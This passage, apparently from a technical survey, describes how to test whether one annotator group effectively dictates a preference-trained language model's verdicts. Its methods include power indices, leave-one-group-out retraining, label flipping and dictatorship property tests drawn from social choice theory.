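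Defenders reply that the index is meant to measure potential rather than actual power, as *Voting in the European Union* states. The economist Dennis Leech, whom Gelman and colleagues quote, argues that every combination of votes should count because each voter has the right to choose freely. Gelman and colleagues answer that treating all voters equally doesn't require treating all combinations as equally likely. They accept measures that ignore the politics of any particular election, but insist that the assumptions should fit voting in general.

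*Standard Voting Power Indices Work* defends the indices with an experiment in which people with blocks of votes bargained in online chat rooms. Two standard indices reflected the power participants obtained, while other indices and simple proportionality did not. This only weakly supports using the two indices on annotators, because annotators don't bargain with each other.

The objection matters little if the question is only whether a dictator exists. A dictator is pivotal at every profile, so its value is 1 however likely each profile is, and a powerless group is never pivotal, so its value is always 0. The assumed probabilities affect only the values in between.

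### Indices weighted by observed profiles

A natural response to the critics is to replace the random votes with observed behaviour. *Voting Power of Teams Working Together* (Zwillinger, 2013) extends the Banzhaf index to teams whose members tend to vote alike. When everyone votes at random, the extended index equals the standard one.

*Voting Behaviour and Power in Online Democracy* (2015) fits power indices to recorded votes from LiquidFeedback, a platform on which members of Germany's Pirate Party could vote or delegate their votes to each other. The standard indices underestimated the potential power of members who had collected many delegations. But as these members gained delegations, the power they exercised grew much more slowly than their potential power, because they tended to agree with the majority.

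A tester can similarly take each recorded profile, reverse one annotator group's preference while keeping the others fixed, and check whether the verdict changes. The share of profiles where the verdict changes is the group's pivotality weighted by observed profiles.

It is important to reverse the preference and not merely compare comparisons on which the group happened to differ. Gelman (2003), in *Forming Voting Blocs and Coalitions as a Prisoner's Dilemma*, writes a voter's power as

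Pr(outcome is y | voter prefers y) − Pr(outcome is y | voter prefers y′).

A group's score is the probability that a response wins when the group prefers it, minus the probability that it wins when the group prefers the other response. This equals the group's probability of being pivotal if its preferences are independent of the other groups'. If the groups' preferences are correlated, a tester who estimates the score from raw records will attribute power to groups that merely agree with a powerful one. Suppose group A alone decides which response wins, each response wins half the time, and group B agrees with A on 90% of comparisons. B's score is then 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, although B has no influence.

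Weighting by observed profiles can also misidentify a group as a dictator. Suppose B and C take opposite sides on every recorded comparison. Under majority rule, A casts the deciding vote each time and scores 1, yet it would lose if B and C ever agreed against it. The coin-flip assumption avoids this error because it also gives weight to profiles that have never occurred. The equal-weight index is therefore the better test for a dictator, while the weighted one better describes who makes a difference among current annotators, so both are worth reporting.

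### Power as sensitivity

The indices so far measure only whether the verdict changes. In *Power Measurement as Sensitivity Analysis*, Napel and Widgrén (2004) define power more broadly, as how much the outcome would change if one player had behaved differently. Averaging this sensitivity over possible preferences, actions and procedures gives a measure of power before any particular decision. In *The Possibility of a Preference-Based Power Index* (2005), they reply to critics who wanted power indices to ignore preferences, and argue that preferences help determine which outcomes can occur.

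This approach suits language models because score gaps and response probabilities vary by degree. In the earlier example, a prompt has only two responses, and three united groups, A, B and C, supply 51%, 29% and 20% of the labels. As long as both responses receive some labels, the best-fitting reward model predicts that y wins with a probability equal to its share of the labels. If B and C disagree and B then switches sides, that probability moves by 29 percentage points, even though the verdict doesn't change. The groups' sensitivities are therefore 0.51, 0.29 and 0.20, whereas their Banzhaf indices are 1, 0 and 0.

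Both sets of numbers are correct. As with the random dictatorship earlier, A decides everything only if the developer sets the model to give its higher-scored response every time. Before calculating an index, the tester should therefore choose the outcome that matches how people will use the model.

### What the calculation costs

For a known rule, such as pooled majority with given label shares, a computer can calculate the indices almost at once without any training. Measuring them on an actual model takes far more compute because every coalition needs its own training run. Ten players can form 1,024 coalitions and 20 can form 1,048,576 (Kempinski and Kachman, 2025, *InfluenceNet*). Three groups need eight runs and five need 32. The same runs can be used to calculate both indices for every group on every comparison in the test set. Repeating each run with several random seeds multiplies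 the number of runs by the number of seeds.

With many groups, the tester can sample profiles at random. The Banzhaf index of g is the share of runs that y wins when g prefers y, minus the share that y wins when g prefers y′, so each run again counts towards every group's index. For a single comparison, 100 runs give a margin of error of up to about 20 percentage points, and 400 runs about 10. Eight groups have only 256 profiles, so running them all takes fewer runs than the larger sample and leaves no sampling error.

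Kempinski and Kachman sampled 10,000 coalitions to estimate each set of indices, which is practical only when looking up a coalition's value takes almost no time. They then trained neural networks to predict the indices directly from the explicit rules that determine each coalition's value. For a language model, those rules are what the tester is trying to find.

Calculating the indices from label shares first can show which training runs to prioritise when only a few are possible. If A has 51% of the labels and the calculation predicts that A is a dictator, the most informative profile is the one in which A prefers y′ and both B and C prefer y. If the model trained on that profile favours y, and the result holds across random seeds, A is not a dictator and no other runs are needed to test whether it is.

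## Retraining with one group left out

Leave-one-group-out retraining needs fewer training runs than a power index, for which the number doubles with each extra group. The tester trains one model on all the labels and another without group A's, then checks which verdicts differ. With one run for each group and one on the full data, five groups need 6 runs instead of 32. Unlike a win rate, the result shows whether a group's labels made a difference to the model. But it is easy to misread, because it doesn't show what would have happened if the group had wanted something else, and the definition of a dictator depends on that.

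### The experiment

The basic procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a fixed set of n contested comparisons from the groups' labels alone, including some on which each group stands alone, and keep their prompts out of all training.
2. Train on all the other labels and record the verdict F_c(all) on each comparison c.
3. For each group g, delete g's labels, train again with the same settings, and record the new verdict F_c(without g).
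4. Calculate the share of verdicts that changed, R_g = (1/n) × Σ 1[F_c(without g) ≠ F_c(all)].
5. Count separately the changed verdicts that g had won and those that it had lost.

The last step distinguishes a group whose labels moved the model towards its preferences from an inverse dictator, whose labels moved the model away from them. Removing an inverse dictator also changes many verdicts, but they are ones where the model had disagreed with the group.

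Every run has to start from a model trained without the deleted labels. Preference training often has several stages, so the group's labels have to be deleted from every stage that uses them. *BA-DPO* (2026), a study of bias in preference training, first fine-tunes a reference model on the response that most annotators chose in each comparison, then uses that model in all its later runs. If a tester deleted a group's labels only from the later runs, the group's votes would still affect the reference model.

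A model can keep much of what it learned in earlier training. Oh and colleagues trained an existing reward model further on one country's labels, then tested it on new comparisons where that country's participants disagreed with the original model. The retrained model matched the participants' choices only 27% of the time, averaged over seven countries. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained models on various mixtures of Democrats' and Republicans' survey answers and then trained them again. When the second round used direct preference optimisation on a balanced mixture, the models stayed close to their earlier leaning. Models with an extreme leaning became neutral only when a clear majority of the new examples came from the other party.

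A group can also influence a model indirectly, if the model is trained on another model's outputs. Liu and colleagues chose pairs of models that leaned towards opposite groups and trained smaller models on the pairs' answers to ordinary tasks, including school maths problems. The smaller models inherited the leaning in every combination, although the training data contained no opinion questions. If some of the training data came from a model that group A had helped to train, the tester should replace that data too.

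### Controls

Deleting labels can change verdicts for reasons that have nothing to do with whose labels they were.

Leaving a group out may remove prompts as well as labels. In PRISM, each participant judged only their own conversations, so removing a country's participants also removes their conversations, and the model may change because it has seen fewer discussions of some topic. MultiPref is easier to work with because the tester can delete either the crowdworkers' or the experts' labels and still have labels for every comparison. With other datasets, the tester may need to restrict the whole experiment to comparisons that at least two groups have labelled.

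Some comparisons may also lose more labels than others. If A supplied two of the four labels on one comparison and none on another, the first would count for half as much as before in the new run. Reweighting the remaining labels can restore each comparison's original total weight. In this example, the other two labels would each count twice. The number of training steps should also stay the same, since a shorter run leaves the policy closer to the base model.

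However, two labels counted twice still represent only two people's opinions, so the new model learns from less information. To measure the effect of this loss, the tester trains another model after randomly deleting as many labels from each comparison as were removed with group A. Random deletion leaves each group's share of the labels about the same. Only changes beyond those it produces are evidence of A's influence.

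This control matters most when two scores are nearly equal. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) studied Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks language models by fitting the Bradley-Terry formula to users' votes. Dropping 0.003% of the votes, about one in 33,000, changed which model came first. Huang and colleagues searched for the votes whose removal would most affect the ranking, so random deletions would rarely have the same effect. But their result shows that a handful of labels can reverse a close ranking, so the tester should report the original score gaps.

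Even with identical labels, two training runs produce different models. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trained ten reward models on the same data and found that their scores for the same response had an average variance above 4. This doesn't prove that the models preferred different responses, because a model's preference depends only on the gaps between its scores. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) gives more informative figures, from five random seeds on the benchmark RewardBench 2. Overall performance varied by only about 0.011, but performance in the Ties category varied by 0.072. When the seed was fixed, the variation in the Ties category fell to 0.008.

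Every condition, including the full data, therefore needs several seeds. If two full-data runs disagree on 6% of contested comparisons, a reversal rate of 7% after removing a group is little evidence of that group's influence. Taking the majority verdict of five runs gives a stable result for most comparisons, but not the closest ones. If 60% of runs give y as the verdict, two single runs disagree 48% of the time, and two majorities of five still disagree 43% of the time. Such comparisons are better listed as undecided than counted as reversals.

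### The signature of a dictator

If A is a dictator group, removing any other group should change nothing. Removing A should reverse every comparison on which the remaining groups would have gone the other way. For example, suppose three united groups supply 60%, 25% and 15% of the labels and the model follows the pooled majority:

| Who opposes whom | All labels | Without A | Without B or without C |
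|---|---|---|---|
| A against B and C | A wins | Reversed | No change |
| B against A and C | A and C win | Reversed, since B outnumbers C | No change |
| C against A and B | A and B win | No change, since B outnumbers C | No change |

If the three patterns are equally common, removing A reverses two thirds of the contested verdicts. A reversal rate below 100% is therefore not evidence against a dictatorship.

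Before retraining, the tester has to use B's and C's own labels to predict what the model's verdicts would be without A. Otherwise the prediction about removing A would be true of any group, because the comparisons that change are by definition those on which the model trained on everyone else's labels gives the opposite verdict. A wrong prediction is informative. If B and C clearly disagree with A on a comparison but the verdict stays the same without A's labels, something other than those labels was keeping it that way.

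The complete signature can appear even when no group is a dictator. Suppose the shares are 40%, 31% and 29%, so that any two groups outvote the third. The results in the bottom two rows of the table stay the same. Only the top row changes, because A now loses to B and C when all the labels are used but wins if either group is removed. If the test set contains no comparisons on which A disagrees with both other groups, A will look exactly like a dictator.

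### When removal gives the wrong answer

In the next two examples, everyone in groups A and B prefers y, and everyone in group C prefers y′. The table gives the share of the remaining labels that favour y and the resulting verdict.

| Labels removed | A 35%, B 35%, C 30% | A 44%, B 11%, C 45% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70%: y | 55%: y |
| A's | 54%: y | 20%: y′ |
| B's | 54%: y | 49%: y′ |
| C's | 100%: y | 100%: y |

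Removing one group at a time can miss a group's influence when another group agrees with it. Suppose groups A and B each supply 35% of the labels and favour y, while group C supplies the other 30% and favours y′. Removing any single group leaves the verdict at y, because either A or B alone outweighs C. A tester who stopped there could wrongly conclude that no group has any influence, or that the outcome is imposed regardless of the labels. Removing A and B together leaves only C's labels, and y′ wins. With three groups, testing every pair takes three more runs.

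Recording score gaps as well as verdicts would also show the influence of A and B. If the prompt has only these two responses, the best-fitting reward model scores y 0.85 higher than the other response when trained on all the labels, but only 0.15 higher when trained without A's labels.

If A (44% of the labels) and B (11%) agree against C (45%), removing B reverses the result, just as removing A does. The random-deletion control would confirm that this is a real effect of B's labels, since deleting 11% of the labels at random leaves the split at about 55 to 45. B is pivotal only because the two large groups are almost equal. It is far from a dictator, since it needs A's support to win and would lose by 89 to 11 if A and C agreed. The reversal would be hard to detect, because without B's labels y trails by only 0.02, and differences between seeds could easily hide that.

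In both examples, any two groups form a majority, so every group has a Banzhaf index of 1/2. Under the removal test, no group appears influential in one example and two do in the other, even though the distribution of power is the same.

### Removal changes the electorate

Arrow's definition keeps the list of voters fixed and varies their preferences. Removing a group instead shortens the list and leaves the remaining groups' preferences unchanged. The result shows how a different set of voters would have decided, which may not correspond to any profile of the original groups' preferences.

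Under pooled majority, the difference is a factor of two. Let m be the share of labels that favour the winning response, and suppose a united group on the winning side supplies a share w of all the labels. Removing the group takes w from the winner's side, so the verdict changes only if

w > 2m − 1.

If the group switched sides instead, w would also go to the loser, and the verdict would change if

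w > m − 1/2.

When y has 70% of the labels, a group needs more than 40% to reverse the verdict by leaving but only more than 20% to reverse it by switching. A, with 35% in the first example, could reverse it by switching but not by leaving. When y has 55%, the thresholds are 10% and 5%, so B, with 11%, could reverse it either way. Reversing a group's labels instead of deleting them detects influence that removal misses, and it stays within Arrow's definition.

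The effect of removing a group is even harder to interpret when the group is decisive because it was assigned every prompt on a topic. If doctors labelled all the medical prompts, deleting their labels leaves no medical labels. The new model's medical answers will then depend on the base model and on whatever it learned from other topics, not on what the other groups think about medicine. Its verdicts may change a lot even though the doctors never overruled anyone.

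### Training on one group alone

When there are only two groups, removing one is the same as training on the other alone. Researchers have done this several times, usually to find out whether annotators' backgrounds affect the model.

In *Whose Preferences?*, Lerner, Ash and colleagues (2024) studied fairness in content moderation. Annotators saw two online comments that differed mainly in the social group they mentioned, and judged whether it would be unfair to delete one and keep the other. The researchers trained BERT-based classifiers on the labels of a single demographic group, with 20 random seeds each, and tested how well each classifier predicted the labels of its own group and of others. They measured this with balanced accuracy, on which guessing would score 50%.

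| Group whose labels the classifier predicts | Classifier trained on that group | Classifier trained on the opposite group |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 62.0% | 62.7% |
| Men | 59.8% | 60.7% |
| Non-white | 55.6% | 58.4% |
| White | 66.5% | 58.1% |
| Under 38 | 60.5% | 55.0% |
| 38 and over | 59.1% | 62.9% |

In four of the six rows, the classifier trained on the opposite group did better, although the differences for women and men are within the margin of error. Classifiers trained on Democrats, independents and Republicans were within two points of each other on every party's labels. Lerner and colleagues found no clear tendency for classifiers to fit their training group best. Some groups' labels were easier to predict, whichever group the classifier was trained on. Even so, classifiers trained on different genders, races and age groups differed significantly in accuracy on the full test set.

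Lerner and colleagues also trained classifiers on everyone's labels, so their results can be read as a removal experiment. Removing the white annotators' labels lowered accuracy on those labels from 64.5% to 58.1%. Removing the non-white annotators' labels left accuracy on theirs about the same, at 58.4% against 57.4%. The drop may come from having less data, since about three fifths of the annotators were white and nobody deleted equally many labels at random for comparison. The results therefore don't establish that white annotators controlled the classifier.

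Two other features of the study could hide a group's influence. The labels for this part were annotators' guesses about what the average American would think, because most of the older data didn't include the annotators' own opinions. Lerner and colleagues also adjusted each classifier's cut-off separately for every test group. If two groups differed mainly in how readily they called something unfair, this adjustment would remove most of the difference.

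A newer study that used equal amounts of data for the groups being compared suggests the opposite. In *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026) used American survey answers to train separate versions of four language models for 13 groups, defined by politics, gender, education, income or marital status. Groups in the same category had the same training questions and the same number of examples. The examples always favoured the group's most common answer. On new questions where groups disagreed, models trained by direct preference optimisation chose their own group's answer 40.6% of the time and another group's answer 28.0% of the time. Before training, both figures were 29.1%. The gap was statistically significant in 16 of the 20 combinations of model and category.

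Several differences could explain the contrast with *Whose Preferences?*. Zhao and colleagues replaced noisy individual labels with each group's most common answer, left out training questions on which all the groups in a category agreed, and used much larger models.

Their 40.6% also shows that a group's win rate can be low even when the model learned from that group alone. Each of these models missed its group's most common answer on most of the new disputed questions, although the training data contained no other group to outvote it. Survey questions often have more than two options, which makes matches rarer, but part of the shortfall must come from imperfect generalisation. A tester who suspects A of being a dictator should therefore also train a model on A's labels alone. If A is a dictator, the full model should agree with A at least about as often as the model trained on A alone does.

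Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, also matched the amount of data from each group. They collected ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, and trained seven models, each on feedback from one side of a demographic divide. Models trained on women's ratings were less toxic than those trained on men's, by 0.035 on a scale from 0 to 1. Training on liberals' rather than conservatives' ratings raised emotional awareness by 0.049, and training on white rather than Black participants' ratings raised it by 0.046. Only 138 participants were Black and each participant rated just five responses, so matching the data limited each side of the comparison between Black and white participants to at most 690 ratings for each quality.

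These effects are smaller than the effect of how the ratings are combined. Ali and colleagues found that training on every individual rating reduced toxicity by 0.242, whereas training on majority votes reduced it by 0.158. A removal experiment that switched methods between runs would therefore mix the effect of removing a group with the larger effect of the method. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, scored toxicity and awareness, so the scores show that different groups' ratings lead to different behaviour, but not which group would prefer the result.

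### The closest experiment to removal

Some research on personalised models assumes that the majority determines a trained model's behaviour. *PAFO* (2026), for instance, treats a reward model trained on everyone's data as "majority-oriented" and trains copies of it further on each minority group's data. Retraining with one group left out could test that assumption.

Liu and colleagues come closest to retraining with one group left out. They chose survey questions on which two groups gave different majority answers, with 200 questions for political party, 156 for education and 104 for religion. For each pair of groups, they built eleven training sets, raising one group's share from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. The 0% and 100% sets each leave out one group entirely, and the other group's answers replace the missing ones, so the amount of data stays constant. They trained three base models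 with several combinations of methods and repeated the runs with two more random seeds.

On reworded versions of the training questions, the models exaggerated the imbalance in the data. A group with 70% of the examples was favoured on more than 70% of the questions where the model favoured either group. In one model trained on written answers alone, the Democrats' share of these questions went from 0% to 99% as their share of the data went from 0% to 100%. Training that ended with reinforcement learning exaggerated the imbalance least. When the models wrote out their reasoning before answering, they favoured each group roughly in proportion to its share of the examples, as under a random dictatorship.

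On questions from outside the training set, a group's success changed mainly as its share of the data rose from 30% to 70%, and then levelled off. So if a group supplies 80% of the data, removing the other 20% may change very little on new questions. That is the first half of the pattern expected of a dictator, even though the larger group still loses some of those questions. Removal results should therefore appear next to the group's win rate on the same comparisons.

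This experiment has only two groups, so it can't reveal alliances like the one in the 35/35/30 example. Nobody appears to have published an experiment that removes each of three or more groups in turn from a language model's preference data and counts how many verdicts reverse.

The controls may be part of the reason, because they add more training runs than one might first expect. For n groups, the tester needs one condition with all the labels, n with a group removed and n with random deletions, and each needs several seeds. With five seeds, five groups require 55 runs, still far fewer than the 160 needed to train on every profile. Three groups require 35 runs, compared with 40 for every profile. With so small a difference, it makes more sense to train on all eight profiles, because the voters and the number of labels stay the same throughout and no random deletions are needed.

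## Changing a group's answers across many profiles

Label-flip retraining keeps every annotator group in the training data but reverses one group's preferences. The tester then trains a new model and checks whether its verdicts follow that group. This is the closest test to Arrow's definition of a dictator, because the voters and the number of labels stay the same and only the profile changes. But a single reversal shows only whether the group is pivotal at the recorded profile. A dictator prevails at every profile, so the tester has to change the other groups' answers too.

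### How to reverse a group's labels

The tester can change group A's answers in two ways. The first is to swap the preferred and rejected responses in each of A's labels. This preserves the group's internal divisions, so a 70–30 split becomes 30–70, and shows what A decides with those divisions. The second is to give all of A's labels on a comparison the same answer. This fits the definition of a dictator group better, since that definition describes what a group could decide if its members agreed.

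Many comparisons are between a sensible answer and a useless one. If the tester reverses A's labels on these too, A will appear to prefer the useless answers, which no real group does. Reversing only the contested comparisons avoids this, but it covers fewer profiles than Arrow's definition.

The result also depends on whether A reverses its answers on all contested prompts or on a random half of them, because a neural network generalises between related prompts. If A reverses all its answers, its labels on related prompts reinforce each other, and the test shows what happens when A changes its whole outlook. If A reverses a random half, those labels partly cancel out, and A may fail to change a verdict that it could have changed by reversing all its answers. Only the complete reversal works for prompts kept out of training, because it lets the tester assume that A's preference on the new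 comparison has reversed too.

### All eight profiles for three groups

With three groups, we can train eight models to cover every combination of keeping or reversing each group's labels. Each comparison then appears with all eight profiles, whatever the groups originally preferred, so we can use the same eight models to fill in a separate table for each of hundreds of comparisons.

| A prefers | B prefers | C prefers | Verdict if A is a dictator | Verdict under majority rule | Do the rules differ? |
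|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y | y | y | y | y | No |
| y | y | y′ | y | y | No |
| y | y′ | y | y | y | No |
| y | y′ | y′ | y | y′ | **Yes** |
| y′ | y | y | y′ | y | **Yes** |
| y′ | y | y′ | y′ | y′ | No |
| y′ | y′ | y | y′ | y′ | No |
| y′ | y′ | y′ | y′ | y′ | No |

Only the two rows where A disagrees with both B and C separate a dictatorship by A from majority rule. If the model follows A in both, and extra support never makes a response lose, the model must also follow A in the other six rows. A model that chooses y when only A wants it will choose y when B or C joins A, and the same holds for y′. A tester who already suspects A can therefore start with two trainings, however many groups there are. When there are few groups, the full table is still worth filling in, because it tests the assumption about extra support and can reveal inverse dictators, vetoes and imposed outcomes.

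Random variation between training runs can disrupt the pattern. If A is a dictator but each verdict has a 3% chance of being wrong, all eight verdicts will be right on only 78% of comparisons. Taking the majority verdict of five runs per profile raises this to 99.8%, if the errors are independent and equally likely everywhere. In practice, errors are concentrated in comparisons with nearly equal scores.

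The table covers prompts with only two responses. With three or more, how the model ranks a pair can also depend on the other groups' opinions of the remaining responses. Suppose group A supplies 60% of the labels and ranks three responses x, y, z, and the training procedure works like a Borda count. If everyone else ranks them z, y, x, the model puts x above y, as A wants. If everyone else ranks them y, z, x, the model puts y above x. All the other groups prefer y to x in both cases, so a tester who tried only the exact opposite of A's ranking would wrongly conclude that A always prevails. Three groups can each rank three responses in six ways, which makes 216 profiles to test, compared with eight for two responses.

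### A dictator test for many groups

Ten groups have 1,024 profiles even with two responses, and there may be no obvious suspect. Computer scientists have studied the same problem in the abstract: how to tell whether an unknown function of many yes-or-no inputs simply copies one of them, while looking up as few of its values as possible. O'Donnell (2012), in *Analysis of Boolean Functions*, describes a test that needs only three values. It is implicit in a proof of Arrow's theorem that the mathematician Gil Kalai published in 2002. For a trained model and a single comparison, each value takes one training:

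1. For each group, randomly choose its answers in three trainings, leaving out the two patterns in which it gives the same answer every time.
2. Train the three models and record their verdicts.
3. Accept the model as a possible dictatorship unless all three verdicts are the same.

A dictator's answers change at least once over the three trainings, so the verdict changes too and the test always accepts. In Kalai's setting, the three profiles are the votes on x against y, y against z, and z against x in a single election, so three identical verdicts would form a cycle.

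*Probabilistic Aspects of Voting, Intransitivity and Manipulation* (Mossel, 2020) gives a short proof of Arrow's theorem that explains why other rules can fail. If the verdict depends on both A and B, then switching A's answer changes the verdict in some first profile, and switching B's answer changes it in some second profile. A third profile can be chosen in which A reverses its answer from the second profile and every other group reverses its answer from the first. Every group then gives both answers across the three profiles, whatever A says in the first and B says in the second. A's answer in the first profile and B's in the second can therefore be set so that all three verdicts are the same, and the test rejects the rule.

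To calculate how often a rule passes, code the verdicts as +1 and −1 and multiply them in pairs. The three products add up to 3 if all the verdicts are the same and to −1 otherwise. If S is the average product of two of the verdicts, then

probability of passing = 3/4 − (3/4) × S.

Under a dictatorship, S is −1/3, because a group gives the same answer in any two of the trainings in only two of the six allowed patterns. The formula gives these results:

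| Rule | Chance of passing once |
|---|---|
| Dictator or inverse dictator | 100% |
| Majority of three equal groups | 94.4% |
| Majority of very many equal groups | 91.2% |
| Coin flip in each training | 75% |
| Imposed outcome | 0% |

O'Donnell shows that 91.2% is roughly the highest rate possible for any rule in which no single voter has noticeable influence and reversing every vote reverses the verdict. Ruling out majority rule among very many groups with 95% confidence takes 33 rounds of the test, or 99 trainings, if the tester looks at one comparison. With three groups it would take 53 rounds, which is far more work than filling in the eight-row table.

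Testing many comparisons at once requires far fewer trainings. If the tester draws the groups' answers separately for each of 1,000 comparisons, three trainings give 1,000 results, and a pass rate of 91% is easy to distinguish from 100%. But the pass rate could be 100% even if different groups decided different comparisons, so the tester also has to check which group's answers the verdicts match.

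The test also accepts inverse dictators. O'Donnell rules them out by adding a test that Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld devised for another purpose. The tester draws two random profiles and builds a third, in which each group prefers y if it gave the same answer in the first two and y′ if its answer changed. To pass, the third verdict must likewise be y if the first two verdicts match and y′ if they differ. A dictator always passes this added test, while an inverse dictator always fails it. Each round uses one of the two tests, chosen by coin flip, so it still takes only three trainings. Any rule far from a dictatorship then fails at a rate at least proportional to its distance from one.

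These tests assume that the tester can create any profile. Balcan, Blais and colleagues (2011), in *Active Property Testing*, point out that this is often impossible. A researcher can run a medical test on any patient in a database, but can't find out whether the patient would still be ill with a different family history. In their active testing model, the tester may choose only from a random sample of existing cases. They prove that testing whether one of n voters is a dictator then takes a number of queries that grows at least in proportion to log n, which makes it as hard as identifying the dictator.

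The test needs many profiles because a few leave too many groups that could be deciding the model's behaviour. Three profiles allow eight sequences of verdicts, so with 1,000 groups, about 125 will match any given sequence, even if the verdicts are random. It takes ten profiles to produce more sequences than groups. This limit applies to an auditor who receives a collection of finished models, each trained on a different set of labels, but not to a developer who can rewrite the labels. The limit is mild because doubling the number of groups adds only about one to the number of profiles needed.

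### Arrow's theorem for rules that nearly meet his conditions

Kalai's formula also leads to quantitative versions of Arrow's theorem. His own version covers rules that rank three options, satisfy IIA, and let each option beat each other one exactly half the time when voters choose their rankings at random. If such a rule produces cycles with probability below ε, it differs from some dictatorship on at most a fraction Kε of profiles, where K is a fixed constant.

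When the same rule decides every pair, O'Donnell's version of the argument implies that

sum of the squared Banzhaf indices ≥ 1 − 4.5 × (probability of a cycle).

If a rule cycles in 1% of profiles, its squared indices must therefore add up to at least 0.955. For a majority of three equal groups, they add up to only 0.75. Friedgut, Kalai and Naor proved that the sum can be close to 1 only if the rule is close to a dictatorship or an inverse dictatorship.

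Without the requirement of balance, a rule can avoid cycles in another way. As Mossel notes, a rule that almost always puts the same option first will rarely cycle, even if nobody dictates it. His general theorem, described earlier, allows for this exception. Keller (2018), in *A Tight Quantitative Version of Arrow's Impossibility Theorem*, replaced Mossel's exponential bound with a cubic one. For a rule that satisfies IIA and ranks k options, if the probability of a cycle is at most

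C × (ε/k²)³,

where C is a constant, the rule is within ε of one that satisfies IIA and never cycles. Keller also showed that the cubic form can't improve by more than logarithmic factors.

These theorems assume that IIA holds exactly and then count cycles. Reward models have the opposite profile, since their scores never form a cycle but they can violate IIA. An indirect test is still possible, because a rule that rarely violates IIA is close to one that never does. The following version is a derivation from Keller's theorem rather than an established procedure:

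1. Give every group a random ranking of three responses, train a reward model, and record its verdict on one pair.
2. Draw new rankings that keep every group's preference on that pair, and train again. Let v be the probability that the verdict changes, averaged over the three pairs.
3. Imagine a second rule that gives, for each pair, the model's most common verdict whenever the groups have those preferences on the pair. This rule satisfies IIA, and it differs from the model in at most a share 3v of profiles.
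4. The model never cycles, so the second rule can cycle only where the two differ, which is at most 3v of the time.
5. If 3v is below Keller's limit, the second rule is within ε of a rule that satisfies IIA and never cycles. The model is then within ε + 3v of it.

Under Mossel's classification, every such rule for three options is a dictatorship, an inverse dictatorship, or a rule that fixes at least one option at the top or bottom. If the model also follows unanimous preferences, only the dictatorship remains. With many groups, however, random profiles almost never contain a unanimous preference. Twenty groups all agree on a given pair in only one of 524,288 profiles on average. The tester should therefore deliberately include some unanimous profiles in training, and check that each response beats every other reasonably often in the random profiles.

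The theorem's limit is too strict to use directly. For three responses and ε = 0.1, it is C/729,000, where C is a constant that Keller describes as extremely low. Even if C were 1, a test would need about 2.2 million profiles without a failure to show that the failure rate was below the limit.

Three groups are easier to handle, because they have only 216 profiles for three responses. A rule that satisfies IIA and ever cycles must cycle in at least one profile, which is 0.46% of the total. So if v is below 0.15%, the second rule never cycles, and Arrow's original theorem applies to it. If the model also passes the unanimity checks, it differs from a dictatorship in less than 0.5% of profiles.

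The tester can also compare v with its value under known rules. For three equal groups with ties broken at random, redrawing the rankings changes about 10% of verdicts under the Borda rule, 5% under the Copeland rule and none under a dictatorship. Training on the same profile with different random seeds shows how many verdicts change from noise alone. If noise changes 5% of verdicts, the test can't distinguish a dictatorship from the Copeland rule.

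### Measuring IIA by removing a response

Sana, Wells and colleagues (2025), in *Quantitative Relaxations of Arrow's Axioms*, measure IIA on a single recorded profile. They remove one candidate at a time from the ballots, apply the voting rule again, and compare the new ranking of the remaining candidates with their original order. For a rule f, a profile P and m candidates, the score is

σ_IIA(f, P) = 1 − Σ d(f(P without C), f(P) without C) / [m × (m − 1)(m − 2)/2],

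where the sum runs over every candidate C, and d counts the swaps of neighbouring candidates that turn one ranking into the other. The denominator is the largest possible total. A score of 1 means that removing a candidate never reorders the others, and 0 means that it always reverses them completely.

One of their examples is a 2022 council election in Renfrewshire, Scotland, with five candidates and therefore a maximum of 30 swaps. The Borda rule scored 0.93, which corresponds to two swaps. Plurality, which counts only first choices, scored 0.80, and the single transferable vote scored 0.73. Sana and colleagues compared five rules across 1,070 Scottish elections, and Borda most often scored highest. It also did consistently well on artificial ballots from a model based on Bradley-Terry.

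A developer could apply the measure to preference training by choosing one response to each prompt, removing all the labels that involve it, retraining, and comparing the scores of the remaining responses. With four responses per prompt, this takes four training runs besides the original, each covering every prompt. The method requires no invented preferences, but it tests only the recorded profile.

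A high score on one profile is poor evidence of a dictator. The Borda rule scored 0.93 in Renfrewshire even though no voter dictated the result. Sana and colleagues prove that a rule is a dictatorship if it scores 1 on every possible profile and never contradicts a unanimous preference. Scoring 1 on a few recorded profiles doesn't meet the first condition.

Their second score, σ_U, helps distinguish the two cases. It is based on the pair for which the smallest share of voters, M, agrees with the result. If M is below one half, σ_U is M/(1 − M), and otherwise it is 1. In Renfrewshire, Borda scored 1, so its ranking agreed with the majority on every pair. Plurality scored 0.44, so only about 31% of voters agreed with its ranking of the least-supported pair. If three equal groups each voted as a bloc and one was a dictator, σ_IIA would be 1, but σ_U would be only 0.5 whenever the other two groups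 both disagreed with the dictator on a pair. High scores on both measures suggest majority rule, or a profile on which the dictator was never in the minority.

### Random profiles and one-sided labels

Real preference data may show few IIA violations only because most comparisons are one-sided. With three responses, the Borda rule always ranks a pair as the majority does if that majority is more than two thirds, the threshold given earlier. If every pair has such a majority, the Borda rule, the Copeland rule and a dictatorship by a group that always sides with the majority all give the same ranking, with no violations. So the tester needs profiles in which the groups are closely divided.

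The quantitative theorems obtain such profiles by assuming that every voter picks a ranking independently and at random. Sana and colleagues call such uniform models highly unrealistic descriptions of elections. This objection is weaker for label-flip retraining, because the tester writes the labels and can make them random. Mossel also extends his theorem to other distributions in which voters choose independently and each ranking is as likely as its exact reverse. Real labels would rarely meet even this condition, because annotators prefer a clear answer to a garbled one much more often than the other way round.

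A more serious problem is that a rule can be close to a dictatorship on random profiles but differ from one in the cases that matter most. Suppose A supplies 47% of the labels, ten other united groups supply 5.3% each, and the model follows the pooled majority. A prevails unless all ten others oppose it. This happens in less than 0.1% of random profiles, so by the theorems' measure the rule is almost exactly a dictatorship. Yet A loses every time it stands alone, and if its views are unusual, most real disputes may set it against all the others. The tester should therefore include the profiles in which one group opposes all the others, however rarely they would come up at random.

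### Predicting annotators' answers

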